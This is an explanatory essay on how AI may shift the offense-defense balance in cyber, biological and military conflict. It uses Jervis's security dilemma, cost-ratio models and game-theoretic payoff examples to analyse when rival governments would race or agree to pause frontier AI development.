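# The offense-defense balance of AI in cyber, biological and military conflict, and how it affects willingness to pause

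## The security dilemma, offense, defense and what a pause means

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of war, compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to stop the attack. In medieval Europe, stone fortresses favored the defender until gunpowder eroded that advantage. Artificial intelligence can also shift the balance in hacking, biology and battlefield combat, though not necessarily in the same direction in each. The balance affects how much governments have to fear from a rival with more capable AI. It therefore affects their willingness to pause, which is their readiness to limit their own AI development if their rivals accept the same limit.

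On September 12, 2026, the heads of four leading American AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within a span of nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A day later, President Trump played the idea down, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Their disagreement reflects an old problem in international politics, the security dilemma.

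### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make its rivals less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, an article by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) that still frames the debate, starts from the fact that no world government exists to make states keep their promises. A householder can put bars on the windows and alarm nobody but burglars, but states can seldom protect themselves without alarming others.

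Jervis's clearest example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could also raid any coast, cut off any country's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, British ministers saw it only as an offensive weapon. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring British forces closer to Berlin. Jervis judges this view half correct. The German navy was aimed at Britain, but the Germans knew that Britain could hold their trade and colonies hostage in any quarrel.

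This could happen without either government wanting a war, which is why Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the dilemma as the key to explaining how states with compatible goals end up fighting. The dilemma doesn't explain every conflict. Germany in the 1930s wanted to overturn the existing order, and no reassurance from Britain and France would have satisfied it.

### Two variables and four situations

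According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage and on whether outsiders can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones (distinguishability).

Jervis asks two questions about whether attack or defense has the advantage. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival puts into forces that could attack. Offense dominance means that a successful attack costs much less than preventing one. The second question is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to strike first or to absorb the blow. A first-strike advantage is the benefit of attacking before the other side does. Offense dominance and first-strike advantage often go together, but not always. A weapon may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to stop, yet leave its victim fully able to hit back.

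The relative cost of offense and defense mainly drives arms races. Jervis makes this argument without numbers, but as an illustration, suppose that $50 of defense cancels $100 of attack. If one state spends another $100, its rival can restore its own safety with $50, the first state needs only $25 in reply, and the buildup dies out. If each addition instead calls for one twice as large, the buildup has no natural stopping point. Whether it is better to strike first matters most in a crisis. If it is, each government fears that the other is about to strike and knows that the other has the same fear.

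Distinguishability is whether the weapons that protect a state differ from those used for attack. Where they do, a state can make itself safer without making others less safe. Peaceful states can also recognize one another by what they buy, and a state that starts buying offensive weapons gives its neighbors warning. Jervis argues that a clear difference between offensive and defensive forces comes close to abolishing the security dilemma, while an advantage for defense only softens it.

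Put together, the two variables give four situations.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous. Even a state that wants only to keep what it has buys the weapons an aggressor would buy, and may strike first. | A security dilemma exists, but a milder one. States of similar strength can usually all be reasonably safe. |
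| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can behave differently from aggressors, and they get warning. | Doubly stable. Nobody content with the existing order has a reason to buy offensive forces. |

Jervis thinks most of history belongs in the top right. Walls and obstacles favored the defender, but defenders usually also had armies and mobile guns that could attack. His closest example of the doubly dangerous situation is Europe before 1914. Leaders expected short, cheap wars that the attacker would win, and once war looked likely they raced to mobilize. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage, and Jervis argues that the same decade would have been doubly stable if decision makers had understood their weapons. What governments believe about the balance can therefore matter as much as the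 balance itself, which is a problem for a technology as new as AI.

### The standard prediction, and a doubt about it

The standard prediction is therefore that offense dominance makes arms races and wars more likely. Jervis gives several reasons. Quick victories are profitable for the winner. A state can't wait for clear evidence of a rival's buildup, because the war might be over before its own factories could respond. It also has to recruit allies in advance, which divides the world into rigid camps. And leaders who expect frequent wars readily see hostility in ambiguous acts. The evidence for the prediction is historical and far from perfect. Jervis concedes that his theory does not easily explain how the European powers got through a series of earlier crises without fighting.

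Some writers now extend this worry to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts have identified several ways an AI race could make war more likely. Offensive and defensive AI seem hard to tell apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of tools that detect software flaws, which defenders use to find what needs repair and attackers can use to find a way in. A foreign government that learns of such a tool therefore learns little about its owner's intentions. That puts much of the AI competition in the top row of the table, where the danger depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage.

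Jervis himself gives two reasons why this prediction may not hold. First, the fear of losing an offense-dominant war could push states toward stable cooperation, though he expects the temptation of victory to make that very hard. Second, he concludes that nuclear weapons have the same effect as a strong defense, although the lack of any defense against a large nuclear attack sounds like extreme offense dominance. An attacker with a well-armed enemy would be destroyed in turn, so attacking makes no sense. Security is fairly easy to achieve, both sides can have it at once, and neither gains by going first. This depends on second-strike capability, meaning forces that would survive an attack and could retaliate.

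Attack can be easier than defense in two quite different situations. In one, the side that attacks first or best wins. In the other, called mutual vulnerability, each side can do the other unacceptable harm and neither can prevent it. It is unclear which of these AI will produce, and whether mutual vulnerability could make rivals want a limit, although the standard prediction is that they will race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies agreements enforced by controls inside computer chips, gives one reason they might want one. Rapid AI progress could undermine existing deterrents, including nuclear ones, and states would then want assurances that their rivals' AI projects will not do this. Jervis's analysis of the payoffs from cooperating and cheating can help determine when states that want such assurances could reach a deal.

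### Pause, pacing, use ban, unilateral restraint

The public argument about "slowing down AI" runs together at least four proposals, and a government could accept one while refusing the rest.

A pause would stop the development of AI systems more capable than the current ones, for a fixed or indefinite period. Existing systems would stay in use. According to Berkowitz, Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a version that would make the most advanced AI illegal.

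Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, did much to popularize the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take the time to make each generation of models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps: evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. He believed that even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for a law that would include speed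 limits on AI systems building their own successors.

A ban on particular uses restricts what states do with AI systems without limiting their development. Two governments could agree, for example, that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon, and go on training larger models as fast as before. States give up much less under such a ban than under a pause, so it is easier to accept. It also achieves less, since a state that keeps the capability can break the promise later. The study of chip-based agreements mentioned above includes a related idea, a guarantee that one state's AI work will not undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power shifts in that state's favor.

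Unilateral restraint is a limit that one state adopts whatever its rivals do. In the debate over the hydrogen bomb, Americans disagreed about how dangerous it would be to hold back alone. Opponents of a crash program believed, by Jervis's account, that the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first. The same question arises with AI. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei says that democracies can slow down alone only as far as American companies' lead over China allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead.

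### Who would have to agree

Any limit that outlasts the American lead needs the support of both the US and Chinese governments, and neither has asked for a pause. On September 29, 2026, six American companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump described it as "morally binding". China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay, which also demanded continued restrictions on chip sales to China, by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security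 wants faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Beijing objected to a slowdown that would preserve an American lead, which does not mean it objects to every limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare verification, the means by which each party checks that the others keep an agreement.

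A pause also depends on the leading laboratories, which train the most capable models, and on the developers of open-weight models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, and nobody can recall the copies. An agreement among the leading laboratories would leave these copies in circulation, and it would fail altogether if an open-weight developer outside it kept advancing. China's leadership has a stake in open-weight development, since Xi Jinping presents the country as a pioneer of open-source AI.

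Laboratories' calls for a slowdown are not a reliable sign that governments will follow. A laboratory that holds back loses customers, staff and investors to its competitors, while a government fears losing its security. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among the companies that a slowdown may be necessary but that none of them can risk slowing down alone. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 statement by laboratory employees, described much the same problem among both companies and countries. Domestic law could solve this problem for companies by binding all of them at once, but no comparable authority exists above governments.

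A laboratory may also gain from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race, and preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. In June, *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from China's Fudan University, had already noted that an earlier Anthropic appeal for a slowdown or temporary pause came days after the company reportedly filed for a share offering at a valuation near $1 trillion. These interests give a foreign government grounds to discount the warnings, though they don't show that the warnings are insincere. They also make a company's willingness to pause poor evidence of its own government's willingness.

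### Why a limit on AI is not like a limit on a weapon

Arms control usually deals with objects that have one kind of use, such as battleships, which hospitals and factories don't depend on. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Each side gave up some ability to attack across the ocean but could still defend itself.

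Developers train large AI models on a vast range of text, code and other data, which gives the models general abilities such as writing software, reasoning about scientific problems and carrying out long tasks. The same model can find a flaw in a bank's software and help to repair it. It can help a biologist to design a vaccine or, without safeguards, a malicious user to work on a pathogen, and a military can adapt it to sort intelligence or plan strikes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject "arms race" as a name for the AI competition as a whole because AI has so many uses, while agreeing that the competition can include an arms race in military applications.

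A limit on the most capable models would therefore affect hacking, biology and weapons at once, along with medicine and ordinary business. It would hold back both attackers and defenders. A government that expects AI to help attackers in one field and defenders in another has to weigh those fields against each other to tell whether the limit would make its country safer.

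## How to tell whether attack or defense has the advantage

To compare the offense-defense balance across cyber, biological and military conflict, a government needs a measure that works in all three. The usual measure is a ratio of costs. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann compare the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1 and defense has the advantage. If the attacker needs to spend only $300,000, attack has the advantage. For other kinds of conflict, analysts use a goal other than taking territory, such as shutting down a power grid.

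Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that a fixed ratio of attacker to defender spending can hide two assumptions. The first is that scale makes no difference, so that if an attacker spending $3 million beats a defender spending $1 million, $6 million must also beat $2 million. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this assumption by tying the ratio to what a particular defender has deployed. They do make the second assumption, which is that an attack either succeeds or fails and that spending determines which. A campaign of cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure doesn't fit this assumption, because it may do a little damage or a lot, and nobody can be sure in advance how much.

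### The balance as a curve

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, a tool economists use to study competition and conflict. The function F(A, D) gives the degree of success an attacker can expect when it invests A and the defender invests D. If an attack can only succeed or fail, F is the probability that it succeeds. Investment can be measured in dollars, in military capability, or by what each side gives up to make it. Dollars are the easiest to count, but what a state gives up often matters more to its strategy.

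They build two measures from this function. The ratio-for-success takes a level of success that the attacker wants, S*, and divides the defender's investment by the smallest investment that would let the attacker expect it:

R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

A larger number means an easier attack, which is the reverse of Glaser and Kaufmann's scale. The other measure, success-from-a-ratio, is the success an attacker can expect at a given ratio of the two sides' spending, such as equal budgets.

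Both measures depend on D, so the balance is a curve that can favor attack at one level of spending and defense at another. It also varies with the goal, the form of conflict and the opponents. A claim that AI favors attack is incomplete unless it specifies these and the level of spending.

### What people confuse with the balance

Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, defines the balance as the difference between how well a state can expect to do if it attacks a rival and how well it can expect to do if it defends against that rival's attack. A technology favors offense if it increases this difference while everything else stays the same. Because the definition compares the same state in both roles, it helps prevent the most common mistake, which is to read one side's strength as an advantage for attack.

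In Fearon's example, the usual account is that tanks gave attack the advantage in the 1930s, though few military leaders outside Germany realized it. Yet analysts also held that defense had the advantage between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, whose conventional forces relied on tanks too. Germany worked out how to use tanks before its rivals did, and it might have done just as well using them to defend. If so, tanks changed the balance of power in the 1930s but may have had little effect on the offense-defense balance.

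A successful AI attack doesn't necessarily show that AI favors attack, because rivals seldom have equally good models. If an American system easily broke into Chinese networks, it might simply be the better system. Evidence that AI favors attack would have to come from more evenly matched rivals, each able to break into the other's networks even when both used AI to defend themselves as well as they could. If the danger comes from one side's lead, it shrinks as the rival catches up, but if AI favors attack, the danger persists and the former leader becomes vulnerable too.

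First-strike advantage is also separate from the balance between attack and defense. Even if defense has a clear advantage on the ground, with an attacker needing three soldiers for each defending soldier, the side that bombs the other's airfields first may still come out ahead if both park their aircraft in the open. Firing first gains a government little, however, if the other side's missiles are hidden in submarines that survive the attack.

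Whether offensive tools can be told apart from defensive ones also does not determine which side has the advantage. Two states may have flaw-finding tools that look the same whether they are meant for attack or defense, but attack may still be nearly hopeless if both states have already repaired almost all the flaws in their own software.

### Disarming, punishing and harm by third parties

Cheap attack can also mean quite different things depending on what the attack achieves.

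| Kind of advantage | What a cheap attack achieves | What holds attackers back |
|---|---|---|
| **Power to disarm or conquer** | The attacker destroys a rival's forces or takes control of its territory. | Only the rival's defenses, since the rival can do little afterward. |
| **Power to punish** | The attacker does terrible damage but leaves the rival able to do the same. | Fear of retaliation. |
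| **Cheap harm by third parties or by accident** | A terrorist group, a criminal or a careless laboratory harms many people, perhaps in several countries. | Defenses and limits on access to dangerous tools. Threats of retaliation do little. |

Jervis's case of nuclear weapons is a hard test for any definition of the balance. The arithmetic of missile defense shows how strongly they can favor attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a simple model in which a defender spreads its interceptors evenly over the incoming missiles. If each interceptor has probability P of destroying its missile, and each surviving missile has probability Q of hitting the target, the expected number of hits is

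Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

for A missiles and D interceptors. Say that interceptors work 90% of the time and that every surviving missile hits. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, while a thousand against a thousand produce a hundred. To get back to a single hit, the defender would need three interceptors for each missile. The model describes a warship, which might survive a hit. A city would not survive a large nuclear warhead, so a government that wants to protect its cities faces extreme offense dominance.

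If the goal is conquest, the answer changes because the victim can retaliate. Fearon agrees with Jervis that nuclear weapons then work like a strong defense, but says this depends on how states deploy them. Forces that would survive an attack favor defense, while bombers crowded onto exposed airfields favor attack because a surprise raid could destroy them. He grants that the argument for calling this defense dominance is "not straightforward", though widely accepted, and that stable deterrence is a more accurate name.

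The same warhead can thus let its owner disarm the other side or only punish it, depending on where the other side keeps its own warheads. Fearon notes that some technologies may allow two stable outcomes, one where both sides deploy their forces for attack and one where both deploy them for defense, because each side's best reply is to match the other. The technology then doesn't determine the balance, and rivals who mainly want to be safe could use an arms control agreement to choose the defensive outcome.

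Neither retaliation nor an agreement between two governments does much about third parties. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, look at the balance from this side. They treat society as a whole as the defender, and ask what pushes an AI system toward harmful or protective uses. They name six factors:

- what the system can do
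- who can use it
- how easily others can modify it
- how it spreads
- what safeguards surround it
- the political and legal setting

The factors that determine whether attack or defense has the advantage can interact. For example, a developer who publishes a model's weights widens access to it, speeds its spread and lets users remove its safeguards. The same capability can also help both sides. In disinformation, a model with deep medical knowledge can help an attacker write false health advice that convinces even professionals, or help a defender find the subtle errors in it.

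Corsi and colleagues expect a single AI system to favor attack in one field and defense in another. They think attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than guarding all of them. That argument holds only while the defender cannot cover every weakness. Their framework contains no numbers, so it can suggest whether a change helps attack or defense, but not which has the advantage.

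### Why growth can favor attack first and defense later

A wall along a whole border is worth far more than twice as much as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter wall. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. France had not extended the line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, so the defense might have done better if both sides had spent twice as much.

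In one model of a ground invasion, the attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. Only so many troops can usefully fight at one point. The attacker sends that maximum to as many points as it can, and breaks through wherever it outnumbers the defenders by a required ratio. A common rule of thumb puts the ratio at 3 to 1, but the illustration of this model uses 2 to 1 and ten points.

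Suppose a defender spreads its force evenly across ten points, and one unit is the largest force that can attack any one point. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole force to a single point, where it meets a tenth of a unit. It loses twice as many troops as it meets, so 0.8 units get through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five, none do, because the defender then has half a unit at every point, enough to stop the largest force that can attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Growth in both forces helps the attacker at first, because it can send more troops through gaps in the defense, and then helps the defender, because the gaps close.

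Software behaves in a similar way. A zero-day is a flaw that the developers and users of a program don't know about. The American and Israeli Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility exploited four of them in the Windows operating system. Attackers search for flaws to use and defenders search for flaws to repair, and an attacker gains a zero-day when it finds one that the defender has missed. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model a program has N flaws, each unit of effort uncovers one until none are left, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, and nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime. An attacker that finds A flaws against a defender that finds D can expect this many zero-days:

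A × (N − D) / N

If a system has 100 flaws and the defender has found 50, an attacker needs to find only two to expect one the defender missed. The defender has then put in 25 times as much effort as the attacker. Once the defender has found 99, the attacker must find all 100 to expect one the defender missed, so their efforts are almost equal.

A further simplification turns the count into a chance of success. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, that each side finds any given flaw with probability p, and that a single flaw the defender missed is enough for an attack. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p). The chance of at least one such flaw among the 100 is

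1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^100

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw (p) | Flaws the attacker finds and the defender misses, on average | Chance that an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 25 | near certainty |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 10% |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real program. The attacker and defender are equally good in every row, so the results change only because both improve from the top row to the bottom. Both find few flaws in the top row and nearly all of them in the bottom row, where the defender has also repaired nearly all of them.

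The averages in the middle column match those in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model when both sides put in equal effort. The illustration leaves out the effort needed to raise p, which may climb steeply as the remaining flaws get harder to find. It also assumes an attacker needs only one flaw, though an attacker may need to combine several. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested relaxed versions of their model, including one in which extra effort brings diminishing returns, and still found the rise and fall.

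The fall depends largely on the number of flaws being fairly small. With 10,000 flaws instead of 100, an attacker at p = 0.999 can still expect to find ten that the defender missed and is almost certain to succeed. Both sides would have to reach p = 0.99999 before the attacker's chance dropped to about 10%. The fall also depends on defenders finding flaws faster than developers add them, since otherwise defenders never reach the bottom of the table. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect a decisive turn toward defense only if defenders can find large majorities of their flaws and keep ahead of new ones.

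Defenders must also repair the flaws they find before attackers can exploit them. The formula assumes that a flaw the defender knows about is useless to the attacker. Suppose instead that defenders repair only 95% of the flaws they find in time. Even if both sides find every flaw, about five of 100 stay open, and the chance of a successful attack is above 99%. Beyond a certain point, finding more flaws does little to help a defender who is slow to repair them.

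The defender could also benefit if both sides use similar AI tools, because they may then find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows. If both sides found exactly the same flaws and the defender patched them immediately, no attack would succeed, whatever the value of p. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore called the short-run effect of automated search ambiguous. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), they cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's view that defenders will eventually be able to find and patch every flaw in a given piece of software, but warn that attackers could benefit most before then.

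The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. It appears when defenders can hold a weak point by covering it fully, enough investment would cover every weak point, attackers can exploit gaps before then, and an attacker needs at least one local success to achieve anything overall. Missile defense probably can't achieve full coverage, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in each other's way. Adding missiles on both sides would then lead to more hits. Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think defensive drone swarms might do better because drones can coordinate, hover and take on several attackers in turn.

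New technology can create a new form of conflict, change how an existing one works, or multiply what each side already does. The first two effects are hard to foresee, partly because soldiers and hackers discover the right tactics by trial and error. The third is the easiest to analyze, and AI lends itself to it because software is easy to copy. An analyst still has to know where on the curve the two sides currently stand.

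### Can anyone measure it?

Critics of the offense-defense balance as a concept object that whether an attack works depends on more than technology. Geography matters, since a wide stretch of water between two states favors the defender whatever weapons they have. So does the way armies are organized and supplied. Before modern supply systems, a king had to pay his army from the treasury while it stayed at home, but abroad it could live largely by plunder, which made attack cheaper relative to defense. The same innovation can even favor attack or defense depending on which states are the rivals. Fearon imagines one that makes battles deadlier for civilians. A dictatorship might find attack more attractive, because the damage would fall on another country, while a democracy might find defense more attractive, because its people would fight harder when attacked.

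Fearon concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to combine all the weapons and doctrines of a period into one overall balance. According to Fearon, Glaser and Kaufmann respond by abandoning a balance for the whole world and asking what ratio of forces one particular state would need against another. Military planners already make estimates of that kind. This narrower question suits AI well if analysts also specify the type of attack, but an answer for one pair of rivals can't be applied to another. In *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, Blagden (2021) still treated it as an open question whether a broader balance exists that substantially affects the likelihood of war.

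Fearon's own method is to look at the wars of a period. If they drag on with few decisive battles, defense had the advantage, and if they are short and large territories change hands, attack had it. This avoids arguments about whether a tank is an offensive weapon, but Fearon admits that an invention could make wars shorter and more decisive without helping attackers any more than defenders. The method also requires data from decades of wars, which makes it a poor guide to AI systems that developers replace within months.

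Leaders may act on a false belief about the balance, as they did in 1914, so analysts need to know what a government's leaders believe in order to predict what it will do. They still need to know the real balance, assuming that both sides use the technology well, to judge whether attacks would succeed.

### Has the balance ever moved much?

A more sweeping objection is that the balance hardly changes, even when technology does. Between 1400 and 2013, yearly deaths in war varied between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people, with almost no long-run trend, even as armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Since the 1970s the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. One proposed explanation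 is that every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own systems, so a technology that helps one activity more than the other may not change much overall. On this view, anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

Harm is a poor measure of the offense-defense balance because war deaths depend heavily on how much suffering a society will accept before it gives up. The First World War was a peak for casualties, even though defense had the advantage. Fearon finds that European wars between 1648 and 1789 were frequent, costly contests of attrition, while those between 1815 and 1914 were rarer, shorter and more decisive. Yet by his measure, the balance had shifted markedly toward attack after the French Revolution. The balance can therefore change a lot even when the number of deaths stays flat.

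People also adapt to what they can defend. They put banking and commerce online because they could protect most of it, and they would have put less there if security had been worse. The online economy might then have been far smaller, with about the same share of its business lost to crime.

Encryption is the clearest case of a large shift toward defense. In the Second World War, governments assembled teams to read each other's coded messages, and nobody could be sure who would win. By the early 2020s, a private individual could download free software and be fairly confident that no government could break the encryption itself, though spies might still steal a password or trick the user. Part of the change came from public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Most experts had thought this impossible until the 1970s. A new method or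 a large quantum computer could undo the shift, because it depends on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve.

The historical record gives some reason to expect people to adapt to AI as they adapted to earlier technologies, but it is less reassuring about what happens before they do. A hundredfold swing in war deaths is a catastrophe even if the long-run average stays flat, and any society wiped out by a new weapon would be missing from the record. The evidence on biology also covers only a few years, because cheap genome sequencing is so recent. The idea that every attacker must also defend fits states and criminal businesses reasonably well, but not a small group that holds no territory, has little to protect and wants only to cause harm.

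## When an advantage for attack leads to a race and when it leads to a deal

An advantage for attack can lead rival governments to race or to make a deal, depending on how it changes what each stands to gain and lose. A government deciding whether to limit its AI development faces four possible outcomes: both governments limit it, neither does, only its rival does, or only it does. Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when mutual restraint is worth more and mutual conflict does more harm. It also becomes more likely when a state has less to gain by exploiting a rival's restraint, and less to lose if the rival exploits its own.

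A British army memo from 1903 shows how this kind of reasoning can go wrong. Britain and Russia could each build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memo, judged that a British line alone would help Britain defend itself, a Russian line alone would help Russia attack, and two lines would cancel each other out at considerable expense. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which biased the analysis.

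Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait to see what the rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could let an aggressor show its intentions before responding because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbors and would have been in grave danger by then, so it tried to control events much earlier.

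Jervis thinks the best situation for cooperation is one in which a state would lose little if its rival cheated but a lot in the long run if cooperation broke down. He finds that a strong advantage for defense comes close to this, as does mutual deterrence, in which neither side can protect itself. An advantage for attack can therefore help or hurt the chances of a deal, depending on whether an attacker can disarm its victim.

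| Payoff | If attack can disarm a rival | If attack can only spread harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Gain from exploiting a rival** | Rises, because a lead can become control over the rival | Small or negative, because the rival can retaliate and the damage may spread |
| **Cost of being exploited** | Rises, up to the loss of independence | High, but perhaps little worse than a race |
| **Value of mutual restraint** | High, but each side doubts that the other will keep to it | High, because it avoids harm that neither side can stop |
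| **Cost of mutual conflict** | May look bearable, because each side hopes for a quick win | Rises sharply for both sides |

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented to show how the four payoffs interact. If both governments pause, each gets 0. If both race, each loses D. If only one races, it gains A but suffers harm h, for a net payoff of A − h, and the government that pauses loses L.

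Suppose an attack can disarm a rival. A government that races alone can then force its terms on the other and gains 4, while the other loses 8. If both race, they stay roughly level and each loses D, which is 3 here. A government that expects its rival to pause does better to race, since gaining 4 beats the 0 from a mutual pause. A government that expects its rival to race should also race, since losing 3 beats losing 8. Both therefore race, although both would have preferred a mutual pause, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Making the race more dangerous doesn't necessarily end it. If D were 7, both would still race, because losing 7 beats losing 8.

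Now suppose attack can only spread harm. A government that races alone gains 2, mostly from civilian uses of better AI, but loses 4 to retaliation, accidents and stolen models, for a net loss of 2. If both race, each loses 8. A government that pauses alone loses 9. A government that trusts its rival to pause should now pause too, because it gets 0 if both pause and −2 if it races alone. But if it expects its rival to race, it should also race, because it would lose 8 instead of 9.

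Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Both governments want the same outcome, and what each does depends on how far it trusts the other. If a government thinks its rival will pause with probability q, pausing is at least as good as racing when

q ≥ (L − D) / [(L − D) + (h − A)]

With these numbers, L − D is 1 and h − A is 2, so the government should pause if it thinks its rival is at least one-third likely to pause. The threshold is this low only because pausing alone is barely worse than being in a race. If L were 12 instead of 9, the threshold would be two-thirds.

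If L falls to 6, pausing is best whatever the rival does, since losing 6 is better than losing 8. L could fall that far if a pausing state kept forces that even a more advanced rival couldn't destroy, and avoided accidents and leaks from new systems of its own. A government may also want to lower L for its rival. Jervis recalls that some American analysts in the late 1950s and early 1960s thought both sides would benefit if the Soviet Union put its missiles in hardened shelters, because a less vulnerable rival can cooperate with less risk to itself.

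Protection makes pausing safer only if it helps a pausing state more than a racing one. If better defenses lowered both L and D by 3, the government would still need to be at least one-third confident that its rival would pause. If they also lowered h by 3, a lone racer's payoff would be +1 and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

A very harmful race can also lead to a standoff. Suppose that L is 6 and D is 8, but a lone racer can still gain 4. Each government would race if it expected its rival to pause, and pause if it expected its rival to race. Jervis calls this the game of Chicken, in which each side tries to convince the other that it will never back down. A government might publicly commit itself to an AI program that it claims it cannot stop, hoping that its rival will pause.

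| Situation | Lone racer | Lone pauser | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack can disarm** | +4 | −8 | −3 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| **Attack only spreads harm** | −2 | −9 | −8 | Pause if the rival is at least one-third likely to pause |
| **Attack only spreads harm, and a lone pauser is better protected** | −2 | −6 | −8 | Pause, whatever the rival does |
| **A race is ruinous, but a lone racer gains** | +4 | −6 | −8 | Do the opposite of what the rival is expected to do |

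### What formal models of AI races assume

Published models of AI races reach different conclusions largely because they make different assumptions about these payoffs. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, study two countries that choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. They work at RAND, an American research organization, and define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives W and the other receives S. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. The countries are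 in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (W − S) > c

Suppose the slower country has a 20% chance of winning, and coming first is worth 20 more than coming second. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, which is worth 6. If the shared cost is 5, both countries accelerate. If the shared cost is 7, they are in a coordination game where mutual caution and mutual acceleration are both stable.

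In a second version the race takes many rounds, and p is the chance that a round passes without AGI. The countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress in each round. With a shared loss of 5, accelerating is worth a net 1 if AGI arrives. Mutual caution is then stable if a cautious country earns at least (1 − p)/p more per round than one that accelerates alone. That margin is about 0.11 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 1 if the chance is 50%. On these assumptions, a deal gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer.

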